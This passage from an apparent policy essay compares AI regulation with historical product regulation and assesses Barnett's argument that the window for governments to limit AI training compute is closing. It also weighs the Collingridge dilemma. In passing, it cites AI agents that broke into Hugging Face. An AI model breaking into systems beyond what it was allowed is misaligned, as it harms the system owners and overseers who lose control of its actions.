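AI changes much faster than the products in the table. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a computing threshold set at the start of a ten-year process, like the one behind the asbestos ban, would be about 59,000 times too high by the end. The trend may not last that long, but the problem has already appeared. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which outscored frontier models from a few months earlier on one test, even though it was trained with an estimated 3% of the computing in SB 1047's threshold.

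A general-purpose model also has no single use for a regulator to judge. A drug can have several uses too, since American doctors may prescribe it for conditions other than those it was approved for, but patients still need a doctor to do so. The FDA's control over a drug begins when a company wants to market it, whereas a company can build an AI system and use it internally without ever selling it. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* asks whether doing so would make a retailer such as Walmart an AI company. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns against treating AI only as a tool whose effects can be traced to a human user, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to describe that way.

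Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all the Elixir Sulfanilamide bottle by bottle, but anyone can duplicate an open model, and even the largest take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a good laptop. None of the cases in the table shows how to recall such a product, and the history of encryption suggests it would be difficult.

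AI developers can argue that restrictions would give a rival state a military advantage. Drug companies such as Merrell could not make that argument when the FDA delayed a sedative. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, and the two superpowers eventually accepted intrusive inspections of each other's sites. But according to one study that Hatz reviews, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, and the United States and China do not yet see AI as posing that kind of mutual threat.

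Governments also want to use the models they regulate, for example to find holes in enemy software. An agency that needs a company's product has a reason to overlook its faults. The US government had a similar conflict of interest with steamboats. Most of the passengers on the *Sultana* in 1865 were Union soldiers going home, and a corrupt system of army transport contracts encouraged overloading.

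These differences matter most for bans and recalls. California can make a developer report incidents even if China does not, and a reporting duty remains useful after a model's weights are public. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to disclosure, testing and staffing than to stopping a model that has already spread.

### The argument that the window is closing

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His argument has six main premises:

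1. Governments may one day need to stop developers from training more powerful models.
2. They should act before training, because they may be unable to contain a dangerous model once it exists.
3. They can limit the computing used in training, but only while they can find and monitor the chips.
4. Chips are spreading, and developers are learning to do more with fewer of them.
5. Dependent users, powerful companies and rival states may make restraint harder to agree on.
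6. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should prepare now.

The first premise requires only that governments might need to stop training. Suppose preparation costs $10 billion, there is a 10% chance that governments will later want to stop training, and preparation raises their chance of success from 20% to 60%. Preparation then adds four percentage points to the chance of a successful halt, which is worth paying for if a halt would prevent more than $250 billion of damage. Barnett calls the costs relatively small. That is plausible for keeping records of chips, but he also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so they would rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would further strengthen some of the companies whose influence he fears.

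The second premise is persuasive for the worst models. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. But Barnett counts as dangerous any model that someone could modify to help build a catastrophic one. Under that broad definition, the window may already have closed. In the water-utility example, a developer that had kept the flawed model on its own computers could still fix or withdraw it.

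The usual reply to the third and fourth premises is that AI still depends on chips and data centres. Barnett accepts that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and that a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. If the most capable models keep needing the largest data centres, a government could restrict those models long after smaller clusters had spread too widely to track, though it would lose control of weaker models first. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model several years behind the frontier could still cause a catastrophe, in which case controlling the largest data centres would only delay the danger.

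Finding hidden clusters would also be difficult. Chips do not give off radiation as uranium does, and governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records would help, but would probably miss small sites.

Rising public concern counts against the fifth premise, at least for now. Barnett thinks people may come to support AI development as they depend on it more, but that job losses or misuse could have the opposite effect. The polls and data centre votes of 2026 show more concern than enthusiasm so far. But public concern cannot undo a technical change. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, but he thinks governments could reverse the growth of company influence.

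His argument also applies to only some kinds of regulation. He designed his plan for an international limit on training, with inspections strict enough to satisfy rivals, and says it is less useful for systems based on lawsuits or company reports. A state can adopt a 72-hour reporting rule, for example, almost as easily next year as this year.

### When should governments act?

The sixth premise leads to an old timing problem that scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand those effects, it is hard to change. Vermeer illustrates this with the internet, whose designers might have made censorship harder if they had foreseen it.

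People who oppose early rules often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896 and raised the limit to 14 miles per hour. Critics say the law let France, Germany and the United States overtake Britain in making cars.

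The red flag law is weaker evidence against early regulation than its fame suggests. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* repeats the criticism that the law came too early but does not try to prove it. Practical petrol cars appeared only in the 1880s, so for about twenty years the law mostly restrained steam engines that could weigh 14 tons. Railways and carriage operators had also lobbied for it. The episode may therefore be as much an example of established companies using a safety law against a competitor as of lawmakers acting too early.

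A better version of the objection is that legislators do not yet know what to require. An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that legislators are applying methods suited to older, more predictable software to systems whose behaviour even developers cannot explain. That is a good reason not to write detailed design rules, but it also makes testing more valuable. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* advises governments to focus on a technology's effects rather than on broad fears about it. This works well when harms appear gradually and governments can correct them, but badly if the first clear effect is a catastrophe.

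The case for acting early is that nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas governments can repeal a mistaken rule. Bad rules can still last for decades, which weakens this case. The red flag rule lasted 31 years, and a clause that Congress wrote in 1958 forced the FDA to propose its saccharin ban 19 years later. An expiry date would reduce this risk because legislators would have to defend the rule again to keep it.

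The best measures to start early are those that take years to build and do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as training staff, recording large chip purchases and requiring incident reports. Detailed technical standards can wait until regulators have learned from using these measures. The biologists of the 1970s followed a similar order, pausing the riskiest experiments first and agreeing on detailed safeguards later. Their task was easier than that of AI regulators because few laboratories could do the research and none yet had a product to sell.
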